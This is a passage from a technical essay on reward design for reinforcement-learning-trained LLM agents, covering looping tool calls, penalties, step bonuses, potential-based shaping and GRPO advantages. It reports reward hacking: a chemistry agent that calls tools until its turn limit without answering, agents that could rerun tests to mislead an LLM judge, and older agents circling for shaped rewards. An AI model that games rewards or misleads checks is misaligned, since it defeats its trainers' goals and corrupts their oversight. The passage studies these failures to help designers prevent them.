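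If loops caused the whole 17.2-point difference for Qwen3-8B, removing them from 51.2% of rollouts should have raised its success rate by about 8.8 points (0.512 × 17.2). DeLoop raised it by 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain of 7.1 points, and the success rate rose by 7.2, from 45.1% to 52.3%. Qwen3-32B gained 7.1 points, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Both larger models regained most of the success they had lost to compression. Perhaps they could make better use of the turns they no longer wasted on loops.

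However, other results suggest that the training data also affected success in ways unrelated to loops. Qwen3-14B looped even less when trained on pairs from the 8-billion-parameter model (9.3% of rollouts, against 12.3% with its own pairs), yet its success rate was only 44.3%. Qwen3-8B still looped in 55.3% of rollouts when trained only on pairs from outside CodeGym, but its success rate rose to 31.3%.

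Repeated calls that returned new information were also associated with failure. For the agent with its full history, the odds of failure were twice as high on tasks with such calls and 1.62 times as high on tasks with exact loops. Those calls weren't wasted, so the link probably reflects harder tasks. Loops probably cause some failures, but the difference in failure rates overstates how many.

Results from other environments also show that fewer loops don't guarantee more success. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B before and after DeLoop-Mix training, using each environment's own measure of loops.

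| Environment | Loops before | Loops after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 55.2 | 27.6 | 37.3 | 38.1 |
| Open-AgentRL (ALFWorld tasks in different agent software) | 79.0 | 73.5 | 43.9 | 45.5 |
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 73.7 | 40.9 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| ScienceWorld (text-based science experiments) | 96.5 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The success rate fell slightly on AppWorld and ScienceWorld, where it was already very low. An agent that can solve so few tasks has little to gain from saving turns.

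### Blocking repeats at run time

A developer can also stop repeated calls without training the model. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses to execute repeated calls and instead returns the earlier result with a warning. With the blocker, only 5.7% of rollouts executed a looping call, but the agent still proposed a repeat on 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without it (69.8%). The agent's success rate stayed at about 25%. Each refused call still used a turn and the computation needed to write it, so the blocker saved very little.

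After DeLoop training, the agent proposed repeats on 13.6% of tasks. Adding the blocker reduced executed loops to 1.3% of rollouts and gave a success rate of 27.7% in a single run. This combination makes sense where a repeated call would be expensive, provided the blocker doesn't also stop useful repeats such as status checks.

Yu and colleagues got more from intervening at run time. Their main agent uses Jev, a fast model that chooses from a list of actions without writing out its reasoning. When Jev proposes an action for the third time in the same state, software can replace it with Jev's next-best option or let a language model choose up to two actions. The table shows success rates in percent, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model.

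| Method | ALFWorld | MapReader (navigation) | Text-based cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6 | 39.0 | 54.0 |
| Next-best action | 88.8 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Language model takes over | 94.8 | 97.0 | 83.0 |

Replacing a repeated action with the next-best one raised success by 11 to 23 points, which is good evidence that loops caused some of Jev's failures. Unlike with the blocker, the agent doesn't lose a turn. But the replacement also has to be useful. On MapReader, the next-best rule solved far fewer tasks than handing over to the language model, even though it left only 42 actions beyond the repetition limit, compared with the language model's 282.

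The extra help from a stronger model doesn't fully explain this result. In a separate comparison on MapReader, Yu and colleagues had a different language model take over either after repeats or at random points, for about the same number of actions. The agent succeeded on 99% of tasks when the model took over after repeats, and on 74% when it took over at random points.

This approach can't undo a mistake made before the loop. With DeepSeek taking over after repeats, 11 of the 100 cooking games still ended in a loss after an irreversible action, such as destroying an ingredient.

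Reminders are a gentler intervention, but they can interrupt good work. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) reports a pilot study in which two language models tried to fix 30 Python bugs, with a reminder inserted when a detector found repetition or an error. Without reminders, the first model fixed 21 bugs and the second fixed 19. With reminders, the first fixed 21 or 22 and the second fixed 17 or 18, depending on which of three detectors was used.

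In one case, the agent needed a missing testing package. It installed the package when it had no reminders, but with reminders it first tried to write alternative code and installed the package only after more failures. Detectors that used only tool names also couldn't distinguish reasonable cycles of editing and testing from unproductive ones.

On three occasions, one of the models, running without reminders, made the same call twice in a row and then moved on at the next step. In their main study, Yang and colleagues therefore intervened only after three identical calls. Across 1,350 rollouts, the agent made a substantive change after 61.6% to 90.9% of valid alerts about longer unproductive sequences. But it fixed about as many bugs overall as the unassisted agent.

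### Penalising observations already seen

Dupty and colleagues put the penalty in the reward during training, alongside a reward for completing the task. Their software stores every distinct observation in a rollout and adds

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\gamma & \text{if the new observation is already stored} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a rollout has $L$ observations, of which $U$ are distinct, the total penalty is $\gamma(L-U)$. At a fixed length, the penalty therefore falls as the agent sees more distinct observations. The agent gets no bonus for novelty, so visiting new but irrelevant places doesn't increase its reward. The rule penalises A once, for call 5, and doesn't penalise B's twelve lookups at all, assuming that their observations all differ.

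The penalty for each repeat, $\gamma$, is 1/40 of the reward for success. One repeat therefore reduces the total reward only slightly, but 50 repeats would subtract more than success adds. A penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, and 1/100 gave the same results as no penalty.

Their argument that the penalty teaches an agent to avoid impossible actions rests on two assumptions:

- Every failed action returns the same observation, whatever the action and the state.
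- A failed action doesn't change the state.

In ALFWorld, if the agent tries something impossible, such as taking an object that isn't there, the game replies "Nothing happens." The first failure in a rollout isn't penalised because the message is new. Every later failure is, even if the agent tries a different action, so the penalty discourages impossible actions in general. Dupty and colleagues argue that the agent loses no information by avoiding these actions, because they leave the state unchanged.

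The first assumption fails for most software tools because their error messages differ. For example, an unknown airport code and a full flight produce different messages, so the agent can make a new kind of error without a penalty. This lets the agent try useful experiments, but it no longer learns to avoid failed calls in general. WebShop, a simulated online store that Dupty and colleagues also use, returns the current page unchanged after an invalid click instead of an error message, so the penalty applies even to the first failure.

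A timeout can break the second assumption. The airline may have changed the booking even though the reply never arrived, so the agent should look up the reservation before trying again. If the booking hasn't changed, the lookup returns a record the agent has already seen, and the agent is penalised for a correct step. Failed logins can also change the state by locking an account.

Even when both assumptions hold, a repeated message can carry new information. An agent that tries two different keys in a door and gets "Nothing happens" both times has ruled out two keys. This matters less in ALFWorld because Dupty and colleagues' prompt lists the possible actions at each step, so their agent doesn't need to discover them by failing.

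### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Dupty and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using PPO with their penalty. It succeeded on 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks. GiGPO, a baseline that compares actions taken from the same state, scored 86.7% and 65.0%. They took the GiGPO figures from an earlier paper, so differences in the training setup may explain part of the gap.

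A cleaner test on ALFWorld compared two PPO agents, one trained with the penalty and one without. Both trained for 100 steps with the same settings and random seed. The table shows results on 128 episodes in familiar scenes and 128 in new ones.

| Measure | Familiar, no penalty | Familiar, penalty | New, no penalty | New, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 39.1 | 57.8 | 34.4 | 52.3 |
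| Episodes in which the agent found the target (%) | 76.6 | 87.5 | 64.8 | 85.9 |
| Steps with a repeated observation (%) | 59.3 | 37.0 | 61.8 | 36.6 |
| Impossible actions after the first, per episode | 9.9 | 4.7 | 10.1 | 5.1 |

The penalty raised success by about 18 points in both kinds of scene. The timing also supports the idea that better exploration led to more success. After 50 training steps, the agent with the penalty repeated fewer observations (51.5% against 66.1%), but both agents' success rates in training were still roughly 21% and diverged only later.

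ALFWorld is a favourable setting for this penalty because the agent has to find an object, and revisiting the same places rarely helps. In these experiments, failed episodes also ran to the 50-step limit, so an agent couldn't avoid repeats by submitting an early answer, as it could in CodeGym. Each setting had only one training run of 100 training steps, a third of the full length. Learning was faster early on, but it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain after full training.

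The WebShop result is harder to credit to the penalty. Dupty and colleagues didn't train a WebShop agent with the same settings but no penalty. They did retrain GiGPO for comparison, and 43.3% of its WebShop steps repeated an action or observation, against 40.8% for their own agent. On ALFWorld, the same measure fell from 45.3% to 11.5%. Since repetition barely changed on WebShop, something else probably produced most of the 13-point gain in success there.

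## When does a step bonus make the wrong behaviour pay best?

The looping agents above mostly repeated calls because they were stuck. An agent can also loop because looping earns the most reward, and researchers saw this long before language-model agents existed.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

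The boat in the racing game mentioned earlier did much the same. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progressing around the course. The agent circled in a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

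Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. Randløv and Alstrøm did this deliberately, while the OpenAI researchers used the game's own score, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) nevertheless describes the targets as a shaping reward. In both cases, the agent could collect a small reward repeatedly and, with enough time, earn more than it could by finishing.

### The break-even bonus

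The same calculation applies to the two airline rollouts. Let $b$ be the bonus for each call that runs, with 1 for completing the task. Five of A's calls ran, so A earns $1 + 5b$. B earns $12b$. B therefore earns more when

$$12b > 1 + 5b, \qquad \text{that is, when } b > \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 0.14$$

The bonus of 0.1 used so far is below this threshold, which is why A came out ahead by 1.5 to 1.2.

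But B could have kept making successful lookups until it reached the turn limit, $T$. An agent that does this earns a higher reward than one that finishes after $n$ successful calls if $b$ exceeds $1/(T-n)$. With five successful calls, the break-even bonus is 0.04 for a limit of 30 turns and about 0.01 for a limit of 100. Raising the turn limit for harder tasks can therefore make a bonus too large, even if it was safe under the old limit.

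These figures also assume that the agent can choose to succeed. Suppose it completes the booking with probability $p$ when it tries, and makes five successful calls whether or not the booking succeeds. Trying earns $p + 5b$ on average, so B's twelve lookups earn more when $b > p/7$. If the agent succeeds 2% of the time, a bonus of 0.003 is enough. The break-even bonus is therefore lowest on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, which are also the tasks where the designer most needs extra rewards.

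GRPO can reinforce B even when A has a higher reward, because it compares each rollout's reward with the group average. In a group made up of A, B and two failed rollouts that each stopped after two successful lookups, the average reward is $(1 + 21b)/4$. B's reward is above that average when $b > 1/27$, or about 0.037. With a bonus of 0.1, A gets an advantage of +1.24 and B gets +0.73. Training pushes the model harder towards A, but while successes are rare, many more rollouts will be like B than like A.

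For an agent that completes the task reliably, any positive bonus rewards unnecessary calls. The agent can make B's twelve lookups, then change the booking and earn $1 + 13b$. Keeping $b$ below the break-even point encourages this agent to finish the task but doesn't discourage the unnecessary calls.

### Paying only for changes in progress

Randløv and Alstrøm's reward had an obvious gap: riding away from the goal cost nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a general way to close it. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. The step reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

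$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. In their survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Yang and colleagues note that $\gamma$ is commonly 1 because a rollout has a finite length. The step reward is then the change in potential.

Klassen (2016) gives a small bicycle example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Each move has a reward of −1, except reaching the goal, which has a reward of 100. Adding 3 for each move towards the goal raises the reward for a forward move to 2, while a backward move stays at −1. The bicycle can therefore gain 1 each time it goes forward and back, and can repeat this indefinitely. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each backward move, the round trip totals −2, as it did without shaping.

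The same thing happens for a circle of any length. With $\gamma = 1$, the step rewards over a rollout of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

This sum telescopes because each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. If the agent returns to the state where it started, the first and last potentials also cancel, so the agent earns nothing by going in a circle.

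To see why shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, set the potential to zero once the task ends. From any state $s$, the step rewards still to come then add up to $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does next. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the average total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing with a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). With shaping, this becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

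The subtracted term depends only on the state, so every action available in that state loses the same amount and the best action stays the best. The equation holds for any policy, so shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies, as Klassen points out. With a discount factor below 1, the same argument works if the algorithm applies that discount to both the shaping rewards and the outcome reward.

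Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy optimal. A different kind of bonus can still be safe on a particular task. For example, if every successful booking requires all four gold calls, successful rollouts earn the maximum bonus for the share of gold calls made, so no failed rollout can score higher.

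### The potential at the end

The requirement that the potential be zero at the end is easy to overlook, but it matters a lot for a tool-calling agent. Yang and colleagues treat a language model's state as the prompt plus everything written so far. That text only grows, so the agent never returns to the same state, even when it repeats a call.

A designer could therefore set the potential to 0.1 times the number of successful calls so far. Each successful call raises it by 0.1, the same bonus that B exploits. If B keeps its potential at the end, it earns 1.2. If the potential drops to zero when the rollout ends, the final step deducts 1.2 and B earns nothing. The per-call bonus differs from a potential-based reward only in lacking this deduction.

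Some of the retrieval rewards described earlier have the same gap. Rewards for changes in the probability of the correct answer telescope when summed, so repeatedly raising and lowering that probability earns nothing. But the agent keeps the reward for whatever probability it reaches before its final turn. *StepSearch* similarly lets the agent keep its reward for finding text that resembles the reference documents. These totals have an upper limit, so the agent can't collect reward endlessly, but they can still change which behaviour scores highest.

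### Why shaping disappears under GRPO

GRPO normally adds up a rollout's rewards before comparing it with the rest of the group. With $\gamma = 1$ and zero potential at the end, the shaped total is

$$R'_i = R_i - \Phi(s_0)$$

All rollouts in a group start from the same request and database, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all of them. Subtracting it lowers every reward and the group mean equally and doesn't affect the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as they would be without shaping. The shaping rewards therefore don't change the update, and if every rollout in a group fails, they all still get equal rewards.

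Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual turns. Suppose the potential is the share of the four gold calls that the agent has made. In the next table, A's sixth call counts as the end of the rollout, so it earns 1 for completing the task and loses the accumulated potential of 0.75.

| A's call | Potential before the call | Reward at this call | Total from this call onwards |
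|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up customer | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2. Look up reservation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3. Search from "NYC" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4. Search from "JFK" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5. Repeat the search | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6. Change the booking | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each total in the last column is 1 minus the potential before the call. For B, which fails, the total is 0 minus the potential, so its last few lookups have totals of −0.75. If the potential equals the agent's chance of completing the task from that point, these totals measure how much better or worse the rollout turned out than expected. PPO trains its second network to estimate a similar quantity. Klassen therefore suggests using a potential close to the value of the state, which is the reward the best policy would earn from there.

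However, the totals for calls 3 and 4 are both 0.5, although one search failed and the other worked. Only the immediate rewards separate them. An algorithm can make more use of those rewards by discounting later ones, but the designer then has to put the same discount into the shaping formula. Suppose B makes its three useful lookups in calls 1, 2 and 8, and the algorithm discounts by 0.9 per call while the formula still has $\gamma = 1$. The total for B's first call is then

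$$0.25 + 0.9(0.25) + 0.9^7(0.25) - 0.9^{11}(0.75) \approx 0.36$$

B again earns a positive reward without changing the booking, because the deduction comes last and the algorithm discounts it most. If the formula also uses $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is zero.

Even with turn-level credit, potential-based shaping can't teach an agent that always fails how to start succeeding. If every attempt fails, $Q(s,a)$ is zero for every action. The agent also loses all its shaping bonuses by the end of each attempt, so $Q'(s,a)$ is $-\Phi(s)$ for every action, and no action looks better than another on average. Once some attempts succeed, shaping can make the estimates less noisy.

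Shaping can benefit older reinforcement-learning algorithms in another way, because many of them store estimates of the values $Q(s,a)$ and use these to choose actions. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping produces the same updates as starting those estimates at values based on the potential. Good starting values can steer the agent towards the goal before the agent has reached it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit depends on the initial estimates and on the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase the benefit. GRPO stores no such estimates, so faster learning in the older algorithms doesn't imply that an agent trained with GRPO will also learn faster.

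### Choosing a potential for an agent

One of the test environments in Ng and colleagues' paper resembles a gold call chain. An agent on a grid must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is the negative of the estimated number of steps left, based on how many flags the agent has collected. For the flight change, completed gold calls could replace the flags, but the potential would then undervalue any other route to the same result.

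Language model researchers have begun to take up the idea. *PGPO* (2026) proposes "potential-guided policy optimization" for multi-turn agents, and cites several earlier methods that replace sparse rewards with signals from step labels, verifiers or the model itself. *ProAS* (2026) proposes shaping the advantages according to progress. The 1999 theorem covers rewards added to the task reward, so a method that modifies advantages directly needs a separate argument that it preserves the best policy.

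For methods that do add rewards, a designer can check the guarantee on a few recorded rollouts. The step rewards, discounted as in training, should add up to the same number for every rollout of a task, whether it succeeds or fails. If B's total is higher than that of a rollout that stops after two lookups, the scheme rewards something other than completion.

Designers often add step rewards so that failed rollouts no longer tie. Under rollout-level GRPO, breaking the tie requires different totals for different failures, which potential-based shaping with a zero ending doesn't allow. A designer who wants to break the tie therefore has to give up the general guarantee of potential-based shaping and find a bonus that is safe for the specific task.

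### Capping the bonus

The usual compromise is to limit the total bonus so that failure can never earn more than success. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, adds a tool-call reward to the rewards for the outcome and the format. Leaving out the format term, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \mu \cdot \min(1,\; 0.1n)$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure, $n$ is the number of tool calls, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the bonus.

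With $\mu = 1$, the bonus stops growing after ten calls, so a failed rollout scores at most 0 and a successful one at least 1. A succeeds with six calls and scores 1.6, while B fails with twelve and scores 0. Without the cap, an unfinished rollout would outscore A at 27 calls.

The cap guarantees this order for individual rollouts, but the agent can still earn more on average while succeeding less often. An agent that normally makes six calls earns another 0.4 by making ten. Success is worth 2 more than failure, so the extra calls raise its average reward as long as they lower the completion rate by less than 20 percentage points. They could easily lower it somewhat, because each call and its observation use up part of the model's context window. An agent that runs out of context can't submit its answer, which happened in the Youtu-Agent team's experiments when the bonus stayed at full strength.

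The cap also doesn't stop the agent from padding a failed attempt up to ten calls. If three failed attempts make two calls each and a fourth makes ten, their scores are −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and 0. The mean is −0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so GRPO gives each short attempt an advantage of −0.58 and the long one +1.73, as it favoured B among the failures earlier.

### Why shrinking the bonus may not help

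A natural response is to reduce $\mu$. As in the earlier all-fail groups, this has no effect on the advantages when every rollout has the same outcome. Let $c$ be the shared outcome reward and $b_i$ the bonus of rollout $i$ before scaling. Then $R_i = c + \mu b_i$, and

$$A_i = \frac{\mu\,(b_i - \bar b)}{\mu\,\text{std}(b)} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\text{std}(b)}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average bonus in the group. The outcome reward cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and $\mu$ cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. Software often adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantages do shrink eventually, but only when the differences in bonus are about as tiny as that constant.

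Smaller bonuses do work in mixed groups. The next table compares the advantages in the all-fail group above with those in a group of one success with five calls and three failures with two, two and ten calls.

| $\mu$ | Mixed group: success | Mixed group: ten-call failure | All-fail group: ten-call failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.62 | +0.03 | +1.73 |
| 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.52 | +1.73 |
| 0.01 | +1.73 | −0.57 | +1.73 |
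| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

In the mixed group, the ten-call failure gets a slightly positive advantage when the bonus is at full strength. With $\mu = 0.1$, its advantage is almost as negative as it would be with no bonus. In the all-fail group, its advantage is +1.73 for every positive $\mu$ in the table.

The balance between these groups depends on how often the agent succeeds. At the 2% success rate used earlier, 85% of groups of eight contain no successful rollouts. In those groups, the bonus alone determines which rollouts training reinforces, however small the bonus is. A designer who sets the bonus's size by comparing it with the reward for success will therefore underestimate its influence on a weak agent.

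As with the recovery bonus, the effect returns when the agent becomes very reliable. If every rollout in a group succeeds, training reinforces the ones with the most calls.

### Fading the bonus out

The Youtu-Agent team starts training with the tool-call bonus and reduces $\mu$ over time. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained without the bonus to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, its early programs often failed because of missing imports, undefined variables, bad indentation or a missing print statement. The model soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text instead. The bonus kept it using the interpreter long enough to learn how, and the team then reduced $\mu$ so that the reward for extra calls would stop competing with the reward for correct answers.

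A second schedule, which runs in the opposite direction, controls how much the method retrains on stored rollouts that scored above average. Their weight starts low and rises, so the model mainly explores with its tools early in training and imitates its better attempts more later. The complete method raised scores on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, by up to 3.8 and 6.1 percentage points over the team's own baseline. Those gains include the effect of reusing old rollouts, so they don't measure the bonus schedule's contribution alone.

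The formula above suggests that the schedule has a limited effect if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Reducing $\mu$ from 1 to 0.1 weakens the bonus in mixed groups, but not in groups where every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds. All-fail groups become rarer as the agent improves, which reduces the total influence of the bonus. But the agent is still rewarded for longer failures on tasks that remain too hard, and it starts being rewarded for longer successes on tasks that become easy. Entirely turning off the bonus avoids both problems, as would filtering out groups in which all outcomes are the same.

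Another option is to subtract the baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. In the all-fail example, the ten-call failure then gets an advantage of +0.6 at full strength, +0.06 with $\mu = 0.1$ and +0.006 with $\mu = 0.01$. The advantage now shrinks with the bonus, so reducing the bonus gradually works as intended.

When the Youtu-Agent team reuses stored rollouts, it subtracts the median of recent group averages from each rollout's reward, and trains on the rollout only if both this difference and the original advantage are positive. Early on, when most groups fail, a failed rollout with ten tool calls could pass both tests and be used as a good example. Stored rollouts have a low weight at first, which limits the damage. As the agent begins to succeed, the median rises and eventually excludes such failures.

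Dropping the division doesn't seem to reduce performance much. In the same paper's comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 86.1% on ALFWorld without the division and 86.7% with it. On WebShop, it scored 67.4% without the division and 65.0% with it.

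## Have agents collected step rewards without finishing the task?

One agent did almost exactly what these calculations predict. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (*One Policy Is Enough*, 2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions with software tools. One of their rewards gave credit for correct tool calls and did not penalize unnecessary ones. The agent trained on this reward kept making calls until it ran out of turns, and 97% of its rollouts ended without an answer.

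### The chemistry agent that rarely answered

The questions come from ChemToolBench, a benchmark that stores a gold call chain with each question. One question asks for the structure of a compound, written as a line of text, and for two properties calculated from that text. Its chain has three calls, and the last two need the result of the first. Chains have two to six calls, averaging 3.15. The agent makes one call per turn, and a rollout ends when the agent writes an answer or reaches 16 turns.

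The faulty reward was recall, the share of calls in the gold chain that the agent made with the right arguments. It didn't depend on the answer. Dariani and colleagues also tried three rewards that combine recall with precision, the share of the agent's calls that match the gold chain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each reward for 100 steps, skipping the usual imitation stage, which could have hidden a reward's side effects.

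| Reward | Calls per question | Calls that reuse a tool (%) | Rollouts without an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 18.33 | 49.6 | 97.0 |
| Recall and precision, tool names only | 3.13 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Recall and precision, names and arguments | 3.06 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Recall and precision, plus values reported in the answer | 3.16 | 3.9 | 0 |

If the reward measures only recall of the gold calls, answering never increases it. Answering also ends the rollout, so the agent can no longer make any gold calls it has missed. Extra calls aren't penalized, so calling tools until the limit is a safe way to get a high score.

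The figure of 18.33 calls conflicts with the limit of 16 turns, and Dariani and colleagues don't explain why. Their other results suggest about 15.7 calls per question, since the agent called 98.25% of the gold tools, or about 3.09 per question, and these made up 19.7% of its calls. We would expect about that many if 97% of rollouts used all 16 turns. Perhaps the model sometimes wrote several calls in one turn, and the precision score left out the extra ones. On either figure, the agent made at least five times as many calls as it needed.

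This is gaming rather than incompetence, because the untrained model answered 54% of the questions correctly. By the same calculation, it made about 3.2 calls per question. Training on recall raised the share of gold tools it called from 86.2% to 98.3%. But because a missing answer counts as wrong, the trained agent can have answered at most 3% of the questions correctly. Otherwise identical runs with a precision term show that the reward caused the change.

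The precision term works through a score called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_{\text{gold}} + n}$$

where $m$ is the number of calls that match the gold chain, $n_{\text{gold}}$ is the length of the chain and $n$ is the number of calls the agent made. Three gold calls followed by thirteen others still have a recall of 1, but their F1 is only 6/19, or 0.32. F1 doesn't depend on the answer either. However, the agent can stop making calls only by answering, so a charge for extra calls also gives it a reason to finish.

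F1 can still be higher for unfinished work in other settings. On the flight change, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.38, which is the right order. But a rollout that makes the three gold lookups and never changes the booking scores 0.86. It scores higher than A because A's failed search and its repeat lower A's precision. The complete gold chain would still score highest, at 1. The chemistry tasks mostly avoid this problem because every call is a lookup or a calculation, and the agent only has to report the results.

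### Better calls without better answers

Dariani and colleagues recommend training first by imitating the gold chains, then by reinforcement learning with the F1 reward on names and arguments. The table shows what the second stage added on the 200 test questions. A language model judged whether each answer was correct.

| Model | Tool F1, imitation only | Tool F1, with the reward | Correct answers (%), imitation only | Correct answers (%), with the reward |
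|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.54 | 95.76 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.75 | 95.93 | 69.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.41 | 95.68 | 65.5 | 68.0 |

After the second stage, the Llama model chose tools better but answered 11 fewer of the 200 questions correctly. Chance could plausibly explain that drop, and both Qwen models answered more questions correctly. But the average share of correct answers across the three models stayed at 66.8%, even though tool F1 rose for all of them.

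These agents finished their rollouts, so this isn't gaming in the same sense. The imitation examples end in full answers, but the second stage bases its reward only on the tool calls, so it didn't reward agents for reporting their results well.

Adding the answer to the reward didn't solve this. The last reward in the earlier table gives half its weight to tool results that the agent repeats exactly in its answer. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value. An agent that sensibly rounded a long decimal could lose the reward. Training was also less stable than with the other F1 rewards.

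In the same experiment, an agent also repaired its own mistake without a recovery bonus. In the three-call question above, it wrote an argument name with a space where the tool expected an underscore. It read the error message, corrected the name and completed the other two calls. F1 already rewards this repair, because the rollout scores 6/7, or 0.86, despite the extra call, while continuing with a bad value would have made the two later calls wrong as well.

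Dariani and colleagues point out that imitation can't have taught the agent this skill, since gold chains contain only successful calls. But the untrained model may already have had it. They show one example and don't say how often either version repaired its errors.

### Rewarding stages of a job

A precision term is easy to compute from a gold call chain, but most software work has no such chain. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards an agent for completing stages of a job, such as reproducing a bug or testing a fix.

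The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. Another language model translates the plan into Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and attaches conditions that should hold at the end of each stage. After the rollout, a language model assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage. Each stage gets +1 if its conditions hold and −1 if they don't. Ordinary code can check some conditions, but a language model has to judge others, such as whether an edit addresses the cause of a bug.

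Wang and colleagues saw that an agent could mislead this judge. If a condition calls for repeated attempts to fix and test the code, the agent might simply run the same test command several times without fixing anything. They therefore added penalties that don't rely on a language model. Code flags a step if the agent does any of the following:

- Runs the same command for the third time in a row, or reruns a command within a stage without having changed anything.
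- Runs only commands that do nothing, such as a timed wait.
- Runs a command or script that only prints fixed text.
- Makes no tool call, except in the final step.

A step that breaks none of these rules gets zero, so the penalties don't give the agent a new reward to collect.

The rules handle some hard cases for loop detectors well. An agent can rerun a failing test after an edit without penalty, because the edit changed something. However, an agent that repeatedly checks the status of a long job will be penalised.

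The reward for a step that breaks no rule is

$$r = \alpha + c\,\beta$$

where $\alpha$ is +1 if the rollout succeeds and −1 if it fails, and $\beta$ is the +1 or −1 for the stage. The weight $c$ is 0.5 in successful rollouts and 0.2 in failed ones. A flagged step gets −1 instead, unless its reward was already lower.

| Rollout | Stage completed | Stage not completed | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
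| Succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

Completing stages can't make up for failing the task because the stage reward is limited. An unflagged step in a successful rollout earns at least 0.5, and any step in a failed one earns at most −0.8.

Wang and colleagues also limit these scores to groups in which every rollout fails or at least 75% succeed. In all other groups, each step gets only the outcome reward. Those groups already contain a useful mix of successes and failures, and without the stage reward, a failed rollout there can't earn extra reward by completing stages.

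### Where the safeguards are weakest

The stage reward still applies when every rollout fails. Limiting its size doesn't help much in that case, because Wang and colleagues' version of GRPO, which compares steps from the same stage across rollouts, still divides by the standard deviation.

The penalty can also be too small in these groups. Suppose ten steps from failed rollouts belong to the same stage. Eight come from attempts that didn't complete the stage, so they get −1.2. One is a sound step from an attempt that did, and gets −0.8. The last is a flagged rerun of a test, from another attempt that the judge accepted, and gets −1. This is above the average of −1.14, so the rerun has an advantage of +1.09 and training reinforces it. Setting flagged steps to −1.5, below every other score, would prevent this.

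Another potential weakness is that the agent writes the plan its stages depend on, so it could make the stage rewards easier to earn by planning fewer or easier stages. Wang and colleagues train the planning part of each rollout on the outcome reward alone, so an easy plan gets no direct credit for the stage rewards that follow.

Even a plan written in good faith can omit a requirement. One test task asks for a list of text-replacement rules that turn a chess position into every legal next position. Late in training, the agent completed five of the plan's six stages, including the final verification, but passed only two of the task's four tests. The plan required only that the path was clear and that the player still had the right to castle, and the agent's solution allowed a king to castle out of check.

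The stage scores broadly tracked progress on this task. Wang and colleagues tested four versions of the agent, from before training to the end of training.

| Training step | Stages completed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| 40 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| 80 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 120 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

The outcome reward was the same for the first three versions, so it couldn't have distinguished them. But this is only one task, which Wang and colleagues chose as an illustration. The plan also had fewer stages as training went on, so the share of stages completed isn't quite comparable across versions.

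### What happened without the penalties

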